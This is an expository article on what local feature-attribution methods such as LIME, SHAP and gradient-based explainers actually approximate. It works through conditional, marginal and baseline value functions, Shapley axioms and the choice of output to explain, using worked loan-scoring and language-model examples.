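# What a local explainer should approximate: model output, conditional expectation or Shapley marginal contribution

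## What a local explainer reports and what it is fitted to

A local explainer takes one prediction from a trained machine-learning model and returns a number for each of the model's inputs. When a bank's model scores a loan application, an explainer might return +12 for the applicant's income, −5 for the account balance and 0 for the age. Loan officers, applicants and auditors read those numbers as how much each input contributed to the score. A global explanation instead describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The two best-known local explainers are LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

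Explainers often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, describes a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Sampling error may explain part of the disagreement, but the explainers also compute different quantities, and more computing time will not remove the disagreement that this causes.

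### Model, case and data

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number $f(x)$, the model output. A feature is one entry in the list. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32 years old, earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 dollars in a current account. Together, these three values are the case, the input whose prediction someone wants explained, which many papers call the "explicand". The model output is a score or a probability of repayment, which the bank compares with a threshold to reach a yes or a no. Explainers usually work on the score. If a classifier has several classes, each class has its own score and explanation.

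The data distribution describes how often each combination of feature values occurs. We write $X$ for an applicant drawn at random from this distribution and $x$ for the case being explained. Suppose a bank has ten past applicants and records only whether each applicant's income and balance are low or high. Its model gives everyone 20 points, plus 40 for a high income and 20 for a high balance.

| | Low balance | High balance | Total |
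|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4 applicants, score 20 | 1 applicant, score 40 | 5 |
| High income | 1 applicant, score 60 | 4 applicants, score 80 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The expectation of the model output, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, is its average over the distribution, which here is $(4 \cdot 20 + 40 + 60 + 4 \cdot 80)/10 = 50$. A conditional expectation averages the output over only the applicants who match some known fact. For the five with a high income, it is $(60 + 4 \cdot 80)/5 = 76$.

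So learning that an applicant has a high income raises the expected score by 26 points. Only 20 of these come from the model's points for income, since the average applicant already gets half of the 40. The other 6 come from the balance, because four in five high earners have a high balance, compared with half of all applicants. Much of the dispute over explainers is about questions like whether those 6 points belong to income.

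### The target and the summary

An explainer computes the numbers it reports by approximating or using some other quantity. The two are easy to confuse in a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, because everything can be read off the formula. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that $\beta_i$ describes the model as a whole, while $\beta_i x_i$ is a reasonable number for feature $i$ in one case. They add that $\beta_i x_i$ implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. If the feature is an applicant's age, zero is an odd standard of comparison, and a different standard would give a different number from the same model.

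Complex models have no such coefficients, so an explainer has to build its numbers from model outputs. LIME generates altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those closer to the original. It then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to these outputs. Its target is the model output near the case, and it reports the surrogate's coefficients. SHAP assigns a value to each subset of the features, and these values are its target. For each feature, it reports the average change in value when that feature is added to a subset.

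*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) generalises this division. It describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses (the prediction, say, or the model's error), and how it summarises each feature's influence. The first two choices together determine the target, and the third determines what the user sees. The choices can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new explainers this way. A complaint about SHAP may therefore concern either its averaging or the values it averages, and fixing one does not fix the other.

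*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers a rival classification based entirely on fitting. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simple function and differ only in the neighbourhood where they do so and in how they penalise errors. This is correct, and it explains why one can speak of what SHAP "is fitted to", since Lundberg and Lee had already shown that a regression with suitable weights returns exactly the averages that SHAP needs. But one must still choose how to remove a feature. In the paper's formulas, that choice is part of the definition of the neighbourhood, where a feature is made absent by multiplying it by zero, so the comparison is again with the value zero.

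Most of these methods aim to account for the difference between a prediction and some reference prediction, such as the model's average output. *CAS* (2026) writes this difference as $f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$ and identifies it as the common target of LIME and SHAP. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives the example of a salary model, where the number for age is the contribution of a person's age to the difference between their predicted salary and the average prediction. This target describes SHAP exactly, because SHAP's numbers add up to the difference, but it describes LIME only loosely, because LIME minimises a weighted error over many altered inputs and its surrogate need not match the model at the case being explained.

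*CAS* contrasts this gap with another target, the expected change in the real outcome $Y$ under an intervention, $\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x]$, where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are two courses of action. A postcode may strongly affect a loan score because it is a proxy for wealth, even though moving house would not make anyone more likely to repay.

### Coalitions and value functions

An explainer measures a feature's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without that feature. However, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the model is undefined on partial input. A function that expects age, income and balance can't produce an output from age and income alone, so the explainer has to supply a value for balance.

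The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players produce and share a gain. Suppose a company's profit depends on which employees come to work that day. A coalition $S$ is the set of employees who come, and $v(S)$ is the profit they make. In an explainer, the players are features, and a coalition is the set of features that the explainer treats as present, with the values they have in the case. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's value when only those features are present. Three features form eight coalitions, including the empty set and the full set, and ten features form 1,024. A company can, at least in principle, observe its profit for each coalition, but someone has to define $v$ for a model.

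Most of the literature uses one of three definitions. In the formulas below, $x_S$ is the case's values for the features in $S$, and $\bar{S}$ is the set of absent features. $X_{\bar{S}}$ is a random draw of the absent features, and $x'$ is one fixed reference input.

| Value function | $v(S)$ | Source of the absent values | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Their distribution given the present features | Observational, on-manifold |
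| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$ | Their distribution without regard to the present features | Interventional, random baseline |
| Baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$ | One fixed reference input | Single-reference |

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains the difference between the conditional and marginal versions using rows in a spreadsheet. The conditional version keeps only the rows that match the case on the present features and averages the model output over them. The marginal version keeps every row, overwrites the present features with the case's values, and averages the model output over all the rows.

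An applicant with a high income and a high balance scores 80. If income is the only present feature, the conditional value is the average score of the five high earners, which is 76. For the marginal value, the explainer sets all ten incomes to high and leaves the balances unchanged. Five applicants then score 60 and five score 80, which averages 70. For the baseline value, the explainer starts from a reference applicant with low income and low balance and changes only the income, which gives a score of 60. The three values differ even though the model is the same.

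With all features present, all the definitions give the model output for the case, here 80. With none present, the conditional and marginal functions give the average output, 50, while the baseline function gives the output for the reference input, 20. The marginal function is the average of baseline functions whose reference inputs are drawn from a reference distribution, usually the data. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls it "random baseline" for that reason.

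If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal functions coincide. Sarpong and Commey write that the functions coincide only then, which is slightly too strong. If income and balance are correlated but the model uses only the applicant's age, which is independent of both, the two functions still agree on every coalition. They differ when the dependence involves a feature the model uses, as it does for most models of loans, patients or prices.

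The name "interventional" needs some care because papers use similar notation for setting a model's inputs and for intervening in the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the name for the marginal function and writes $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(S)]$, where "do" means that the features in $S$ are set rather than observed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes explicit that this sets the numbers that enter the program and leaves the applicant's actual income unchanged. *Null importance* (2026) uses nearly the same expression for causal Shapley values, which rest on a causal value function. There the intervention takes place in the world, and a higher income may in time produce a higher balance.

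SHAP has had two of these meanings. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional function. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they approximated that function by assuming independent features, which gives the marginal function. Günther and colleagues say that the marginal version is the common one in 2026 and that the Python package shap implements it. A "SHAP value" in a published paper can therefore refer to either version.

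### Two meanings of "marginal"

"Marginal" has one meaning in economics and another in statistics, and research on explainers uses both, sometimes on the same page. The economist's marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. In this sense the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

In statistics, the marginal distribution of some variables is their distribution when one ignores the rest. In the table of ten applicants, the totals in the bottom margin, five low balances and five high, are the marginal distribution of balance. The marginal value function is named after this distribution. It has no special connection to marginal contributions, which one can also compute from a conditional value function. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), for example, defines a feature's marginal contribution as a difference between conditional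 values.

For the applicant with the high income and the high balance, the marginal contribution of income to the empty coalition is $76 - 50 = 26$ under the conditional function, $70 - 50 = 20$ under the marginal function and $60 - 20 = 40$ under the baseline function. A feature's marginal contribution can also depend on which features are already in the coalition. Under the conditional function, a high balance adds 22 points when it joins first ($72 - 50$) but only 4 when income is already present ($80 - 76$), because most of the information the balance provides is already available from income. Under the marginal function, it adds 10 in both cases. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can join.

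An explainer can use model output, conditional expectation and marginal contribution together, as SHAP does in its original definition. A model output is what $f$ returns for one complete input. A conditional expectation is an average of such outputs and is one possible value function. A marginal contribution is a difference between two values of whichever value function has been chosen. Asking for "the Shapley marginal contribution" therefore does not specify which number to compute unless the value function is also given.

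The main decisions are whether to fit a surrogate to outputs near the case or to work with coalitions, and, with coalitions, which value function to use. *Null importance* shows that even the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function.

### Two examples

Two small examples show most of the differences. Each has two features and therefore only four coalitions, so a reader can check every number by hand.

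**Example 1: a correlated feature that the model ignores.** The features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model is

$$f(x) = 3x_1,$$

and the case is $(2, 1)$. One may think of $x_1$ as income and $x_2$ as the rent that an applicant pays, both measured from the average: high earners tend to pay high rents, but the bank's formula contains only income. This makes $x_2$ an unused feature, one whose value never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. The model output is 6 and the average output is 0, so there is a gap of 6 to account for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues study a close relative of this set-up, with three normal features, the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and the case $(1, 1, 1)$, and vary the correlation.

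**Example 2: three models that agree on all the data.** Two features take only the values 0 and 1 and are always equal, with half of all inputs at $(0, 0)$ and half at $(1, 1)$. A bank might produce such data by storing one fact twice, for example as "has a savings account" and "savings account number on file". The case to explain is $(1, 1)$. Janzing and colleagues use this distribution with the model $x_1$, and this example adds two more models.

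| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of the data | Model A: $x_1$ | Model B: $x_2$ | Model C: $x_1 + 10x_1(1 - x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | one half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | one half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | none | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| $(0, 1)$ | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are off-data, meaning that the data distribution never produces them. Frye and colleagues show how to construct such families of models in general. If the features obey a constraint, adding a term that is zero whenever the constraint holds does not change the model's output on real data. Here the constraint is $x_1 = x_2$. Model B is model A minus $(x_1 - x_2)$, and model C is model A plus a term that is zero whenever the two features are equal. All three return 1 for the case and 1/2 on average. A bank that tested them on new applicants would find no difference between them, because every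 applicant would fall into one of the first two rows.

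## Approximating the model's output near the case

One way to explain a prediction is to describe how the model's output changes as the inputs move away from the case. This takes no coalitions. For a smooth model, the simplest description is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Entry $i$ of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In Example 1, where $f(x) = 3x_1$, the gradient is $(3, 0)$ everywhere. One more unit of income raises the score by 3, and a higher rent doesn't change it.

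The gradient can mislead because it describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood of the case. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even for features that the tree relies on. Smooth models have a milder version of the problem. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ at $x = 0$ is $-3$, but raising $x$ from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 18.

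One can instead sample points around the case and fit a straight line to the model's outputs. If the points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the case, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average gradient over those points. For this model the slope is $3\sigma^2 - 3$, which gives $-2.25$ for $\sigma = 0.5$, zero for $\sigma = 1$ and $+9$ for $\sigma = 2$. All three slopes are correct for the same model and case, and they differ even in sign because the neighbourhoods differ in width.

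*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies two explainers, each based on one side of this equality. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case, and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features, fits a linear model to the model's outputs on such copies. On average they return the same values, but SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples in the experiments.

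### LIME step by step

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees and for models whose internals are secret. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case as a list of simple components that can be present or absent. These are words in a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

1. It switches off random components, by deleting words or greying out patches. Each altered version is a list $z'$ of ones and zeros.
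2. It turns each $z'$ back into a full input $z$ and asks the model for $f(z)$.
3. It gives each sample the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance from the case and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear surrogate with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients, so that the explanation stays short.

The surrogate minimises the weighted squared error

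$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w_0 - w_1 z'_1 - \dots - w_m z'_m\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $m$ is the number of components. An exact search for the best $K$ components would take too long. LIME therefore picks them with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits the chosen ones again by least squares.

Each coefficient $w_i$ is a slope of $f$, smoothed over the samples. Because a component is either present or absent, this slope is roughly how much higher the output is with component $i$ than without it, averaged over versions of the case that include different sets of the other components.

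Ribeiro and colleagues used such slopes to find a flaw in a classifier they had trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. The components limit what LIME can find. If a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image will explain why, because the tint covers the whole picture.

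### How the settings change the coefficients

It's less clear what switching off a feature means in a table of numbers, so the public implementation of LIME splits each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. For every sample, it draws a random bin for each feature and then a random value inside that bin. The component $z'_i$ is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the case. The draws are independent, so the samples don't preserve correlations between features.

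Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the coefficients that this procedure approaches as the number of samples grows. For a wide kernel, their formula reduces to a difference of two averages over LIME's samples:

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_i \text{ in the case's bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_i \text{ in another bin}].$$

The default kernel is fairly wide, so the default explanation is not very local. Garreau and von Luxburg give the kernel's width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. At that width, a sample that differs from the case in every bin still gets about half the weight of one that matches it in every bin.

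In Example 1, the applicant's income of 2 is in the top quarter. Suppose for simplicity that LIME's values within each bin follow the data. Incomes in the top quarter average 1.27 and the rest average $-0.42$, so the income coefficient is $3 \times 1.69 \approx 5.1$. This is the effect of having an income in the top quarter rather than elsewhere, which differs from both the slope of 3 and the gap of 6 between the prediction and the average. Rent's coefficient is 0, apart from sampling noise, because the model does not use rent.

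Garreau and von Luxburg also found that two applicants who fall into the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model scores them differently. In their example of a linear model with data spread evenly between $-10$ and 10, and a case near the middle, moving from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero, because the case then lies in the central bin, whose average equals the average of the others.

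The kernel width affects the coefficients only when the model is nonlinear. For a nonlinear model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width grew, as does the slope of a line fitted to $x^3 - 3x$. As the width shrinks towards zero, so do all the coefficients, because only samples in the case's own bins keep weight, and those samples are identical inputs to the surrogate.

In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the same two researchers studied a simplified LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from the case. In this version, the width matters even for a linear model. They explained $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight further features that the model ignores. At a width of 1, the two used features got coefficients of about 11.4 and $-4.1$, although their slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ vanished while that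 of $x_1$ did not, so a user would have concluded that the model ignores $x_2$. The default implementation avoids this failure, but its dependence on the number of bins can hide a feature in the same way.

Later work extended the analysis to text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a formula for word coefficients and shows that they are sensible for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, the coefficient of a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients. For each pixel, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the case and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel's value.

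Small neighbourhoods also require many samples. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's coefficients come close to their limit with enough samples, but the number required by the guarantee grows with $2^{4d}$ and with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$. Each extra feature multiplies it by at least 16, and narrowing the kernel from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 0.5$ multiplies it by about 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer samples may be enough in practice, but it suggests why very local explanations from LIME tend to be unstable.

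### Eight explainers as one fitting problem

Han and colleagues write all of these methods in the form

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\bigl[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is a linear surrogate, $\xi$ is the random noise that creates the neighbourhood and $\ell$ measures the error, either in the outputs or in the gradients. The eight explainers use three kinds of noise. Applying them to Example 1 shows what this choice does to the numbers.

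| How the explainer alters the case | Explainers | Numbers for $f(x) = 3x_1$ at $(2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise to the features | C-LIME, SmoothGrad, and the gradient as the noise shrinks to nothing | 3 and 0 |
| Scales all features towards zero together | Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | 6 and 0 |
| Sets some features to zero | LIME, Occlusion, KernelSHAP (SHAP computed by regression) | 6 and 0 |

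LIME's result is 6 here and 5.1 above because Han and colleagues describe a version that replaces absent features with zero, while the public implementation uses bins.

A "no free lunch" theorem shows that no surrogate is accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is itself as simple as the surrogate. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best linear model. However well a linear surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. For $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, the line with slope $-3$ through the origin is off by 0.001 at $x = 0.1$ and by 27 at $x = 3$.

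The theorem alone is a weak reason to worry, because the bad neighbourhood only has to include one badly fitted input, perhaps one that nobody would ever ask about. The experiments are stronger evidence. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from data on countries, then altered the features that each explainer had ranked as least important. If an explainer is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group did best on the test that altered inputs in roughly the same way as its own methods, so such a benchmark partly measures whether the explainer and the test use the same neighbourhood.

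Han and colleagues also propose choosing an explainer by whether it recovers the coefficients of a linear model. For continuous features, this rule favours methods that add noise, which return 3 in Example 1, over the others, which return 6. The 3 is a slope, which measures how the applicant's score would respond to a little more income, while the 6 is the part of the score that comes from having an income of 2 rather than 0. The rule is a good reason to prefer 3 only if the user wants a slope.

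### What slopes leave out

The applicant in Example 1 scores 6 points above average, but the slopes 3 and 0 are not meant to add up to 6. An applicant with an income of $-5$ would score $-15$ and get the same slopes.

To turn a slope into a share of the prediction, we need a reference point, which the gradient does not supply. The applicant's income contributes 6 compared with the average income of 0, but 3 compared with an income of 1. If the model is nonlinear, even a reference point isn't enough. For $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, the output at the case $x = 2$ is 2 higher than at $x = 0$, but the slope at the case times the distance is $9 \times 2 = 18$.

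LIME builds in a comparison, such as a word's presence against its absence or one bin against the others. Its coefficients still don't divide the prediction among the features, because the surrogate's output can differ from the model's at the case being explained. In the simplified setting of *Explaining the Explainer*, this error generally does not shrink to zero, even when the model is linear and there are many samples.

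In Example 2, the three models agree on all real data, but fitting their outputs gives different explanations. A line fitted with equal weights to all four inputs has coefficients 1 and 0 for model A, 0 and 1 for model B, and 6 and $-5$ for model C. If almost all the weight goes to the case and the two inputs next to it, with far more on the case than on its neighbours, the coefficients for model C approach 1 and $-10$. These differences are useful to a programmer who wants to know what the code does, but an applicant would learn from the $-5$ only about combinations of features that never occur.

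Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that a gradient is uninformative about a model's other predictions unless the user can assume some limit on the model's complexity. Drawing more samples would not settle how much a local explanation reveals about those other predictions.

### Which output the explainer should follow

So far $f(x)$ has been a single agreed number, but a classifier offers several. Suppose a model has two features that are either 0 or 1, and computes the log-odds of repayment as

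$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -4 + 2x_1 + 2x_2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of repayment. The probability is 0.02 with both features off, 0.12 with one on and 0.50 with both on. The bank approves the loan if $p$ is at least 0.5. The table shows what happens to each output when $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1.

| Output | Change if $x_2 = 0$ | Change if $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +2 | +2 |
| Probability | +0.10 | +0.38 |
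| Label (1 = approve) | 0 | +1 |
| Loss, if the applicant repaid | −1.89 | −1.43 |
| Loss, if the applicant defaulted | +0.11 | +0.57 |

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It measures the model's error, so an explainer can use it only once the outcome is known. The same feature lowers or raises the loss depending on that outcome.

Log-odds are the natural choice for this model, because the contribution of $x_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$ and any neighbourhood gives the same slope. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining log-odds because these explanations are sums, and probabilities do not generally add up. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that this can work well for weighted naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up one log-odds term per feature. In the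 two-class case, the terms differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every individual. Log-odds have less of an advantage for a deep network, where they are usually not a sum of separate terms either.

However, few people think in log-odds. An increase of 2 can take an applicant from 12% to 50% or from 98.2% to 99.8%, and a loan officer would care far more about the first change. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues that probabilities can be better for communicating findings, and shows that the two scales can rank features differently across a dataset.

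At a single case, the plain gradient ranks features the same way whether the output is the probability or the log-odds. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-odds times $p(1-p)$, which is the same factor for every feature. An explainer that averages over many inputs can give different rankings, and even different signs, for the two outputs.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the choice of model output changes the sign or ranking of Shapley values. They simulated a million cases with two independent features whose effects on the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1. With average log-odds of 0, the Shapley values for log-odds and probability had opposite signs in 6.5% of cases and gave a different most important feature in 3.5%. The values for log-odds and the yes-or-no label had opposite signs in 21.6%.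 When the effects were a hundred times smaller, the values for log-odds and probability almost always agreed, because the curve linking log-odds to probability is nearly straight over a short range.

A feature's contributions to the log-odds and to the probability can differ in sign because learning the feature's value makes the prediction less uncertain. If the value is exactly average, learning it leaves the expected log-odds unchanged, so the contribution on that scale is 0. But when the average log-odds are positive, the reduced uncertainty raises the expected probability, so the contribution to the probability is positive.

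Kumar and Chandran advise using the output that the bank uses, which is the label if the model approves or rejects loans and the probability if it estimates default rates. This is sensible, but the label is a poor target for a local surrogate. If every sample near a rejected applicant is also rejected, all the coefficients are zero and the applicant learns nothing. Close to the threshold, tiny differences between applicants can produce very different explanations. For someone well below the threshold, the log-odds or the probability at least show which features moved the score towards approval.

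Methods also differ in which model output they explain. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's $f(x)$ for a classifier as a class probability or a yes-or-no indicator, while Sarpong and Commey use the class's raw score before the model converts it into a probability. Differences between LIME and SHAP results on the same classifier may therefore partly reflect the different scales.

### When the output is text

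A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. An answer therefore comes with many numbers, and the researcher has to choose or construct the one to explain.

A model's output is easiest to approximate when the answer is a choice from a list. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about videos and explained the logit of the answer's letter. They divided each explanation by its largest absolute value because some models have larger logits than others. The scaled values show how much each video frame and word mattered relative to the others, but not in absolute terms.

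*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains a score computed from FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial text as positive, neutral or negative. The score is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". It was 0.94 for a sentence about strong quarterly earnings and $-0.04$ for a neutral reference sentence. The explanation attributed 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to the word "strong".

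For free text, a common choice is the log-probability of the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) defines it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the answer's tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of a ratio, namely the answer's probability given the full prompt, divided by its probability without the information from that token. If losing a token cuts the probability from 0.20 to 0.05, the token scores $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Both measures concern the exact wording of the answer, and a paraphrase with the same meaning counts as a different output.

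If only the model's text is available, the explainer needs another measure. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares methods by logical entailment between texts, similarity of meaning and log-likelihood. The paper's own method beat simple string matching on entailment but did worse on log-likelihood, because repeated phrases make the original wording more likely.

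Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested how much an explanation depends on whether it explains a token's logit, log-probability or probability, keeping the model, prompts and explainer fixed. He applied Integrated Gradients to a small open model's answers to 120 factual questions. The rankings of the prompt's tokens correlated at only 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. The low correlation between log-probability and probability is surprising, because a higher log-probability always means a higher probability. For one token at one input, the gradients of the two would rank the prompt's tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real prompt, and the token's probability changes along that path, so the two totals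 can give different rankings.

The researcher must also decide which text can receive credit, because the model reads its own earlier words when it predicts the next one. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but "black" is the reason the model chooses that colour. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, more than the 25% that went to the user's question. When he held those tokens fixed and divided the credit among the prompt's tokens alone, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two versions.

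These figures come from short answers and a single explainer, but the mistake they point to matters in practice. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and an explainer attributes the fact mostly to the words just before it. This explanation shows only what helped to predict the next word, but a developer might take it to mean that the document played no part. To find out which part of the document led to the invented fact, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and explain the output in terms of the document alone.

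## Averaging marginal contributions: what the Shapley value settles and what it leaves open

The Shapley value divides a prediction into shares by treating the features as players in a game, whereas a slope describes how the output changes near the case. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to work out how much the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

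### Two formulas for the same average

Suppose the features join one at a time in a random order, and each gets the change in value at the moment it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average over all $d!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Many orders give the same marginal contribution, because it depends on which features joined before $i$ but not on their sequence. For a given coalition $S$, there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features in front of $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those behind it. Grouping the orders by coalition gives the subset form:

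$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. With three features, joining the empty coalition has weight 1/3, joining each of the two single features has weight 1/6, and joining the pair has weight 1/3. Each coalition size gets the same total weight.

The bank's applicant with a high income and a high balance has only two features, so each Shapley value is the average of two marginal contributions.

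| Value function | Income joins first / second | Income's Shapley value | Balance joins first / second | Balance's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 26 / 8 | 17 | 22 / 4 | 13 |
| Marginal | 20 / 20 | 20 | 10 / 10 | 10 |
| Baseline | 40 / 40 | 40 | 20 / 20 | 20 |

The shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score of 80 and the value of the empty coalition. This gap is 30 under the conditional and marginal functions and 60 under the baseline function.

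### Why the axioms leave only one answer

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition of the others get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature whose marginal contributions are all zero gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

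The Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists only three axioms, because Shapley's original version of efficiency also covers features that contribute nothing.

The argument that these axioms fix the answer starts with a simple game, in which a coalition is worth $c$ if it contains every feature in some group $T$, and nothing otherwise. Features outside $T$ never contribute, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. Those shares add up to $c$ by efficiency, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$.

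Once we subtract $v(\emptyset)$, any value function is a sum of such simple games, one for each group of features. We can find them by working up from the smallest groups. Under the conditional function, the applicant's income is worth 26 alone and the balance 22 alone. Together they are worth only 30, so the game for the pair is worth $30 - 26 - 22 = -18$. Each feature takes half of that, and additivity lets us add this share to the feature's value alone, which gives 17 for income and 13 for the balance, as in the table.

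*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that we only need to accept the axioms for games formed by adding and subtracting the subgames of $v$, which are the games that remain when only some of the players count. This addresses a possible objection to additivity, that it asks us to accept the axioms for many games that have nothing to do with the model.

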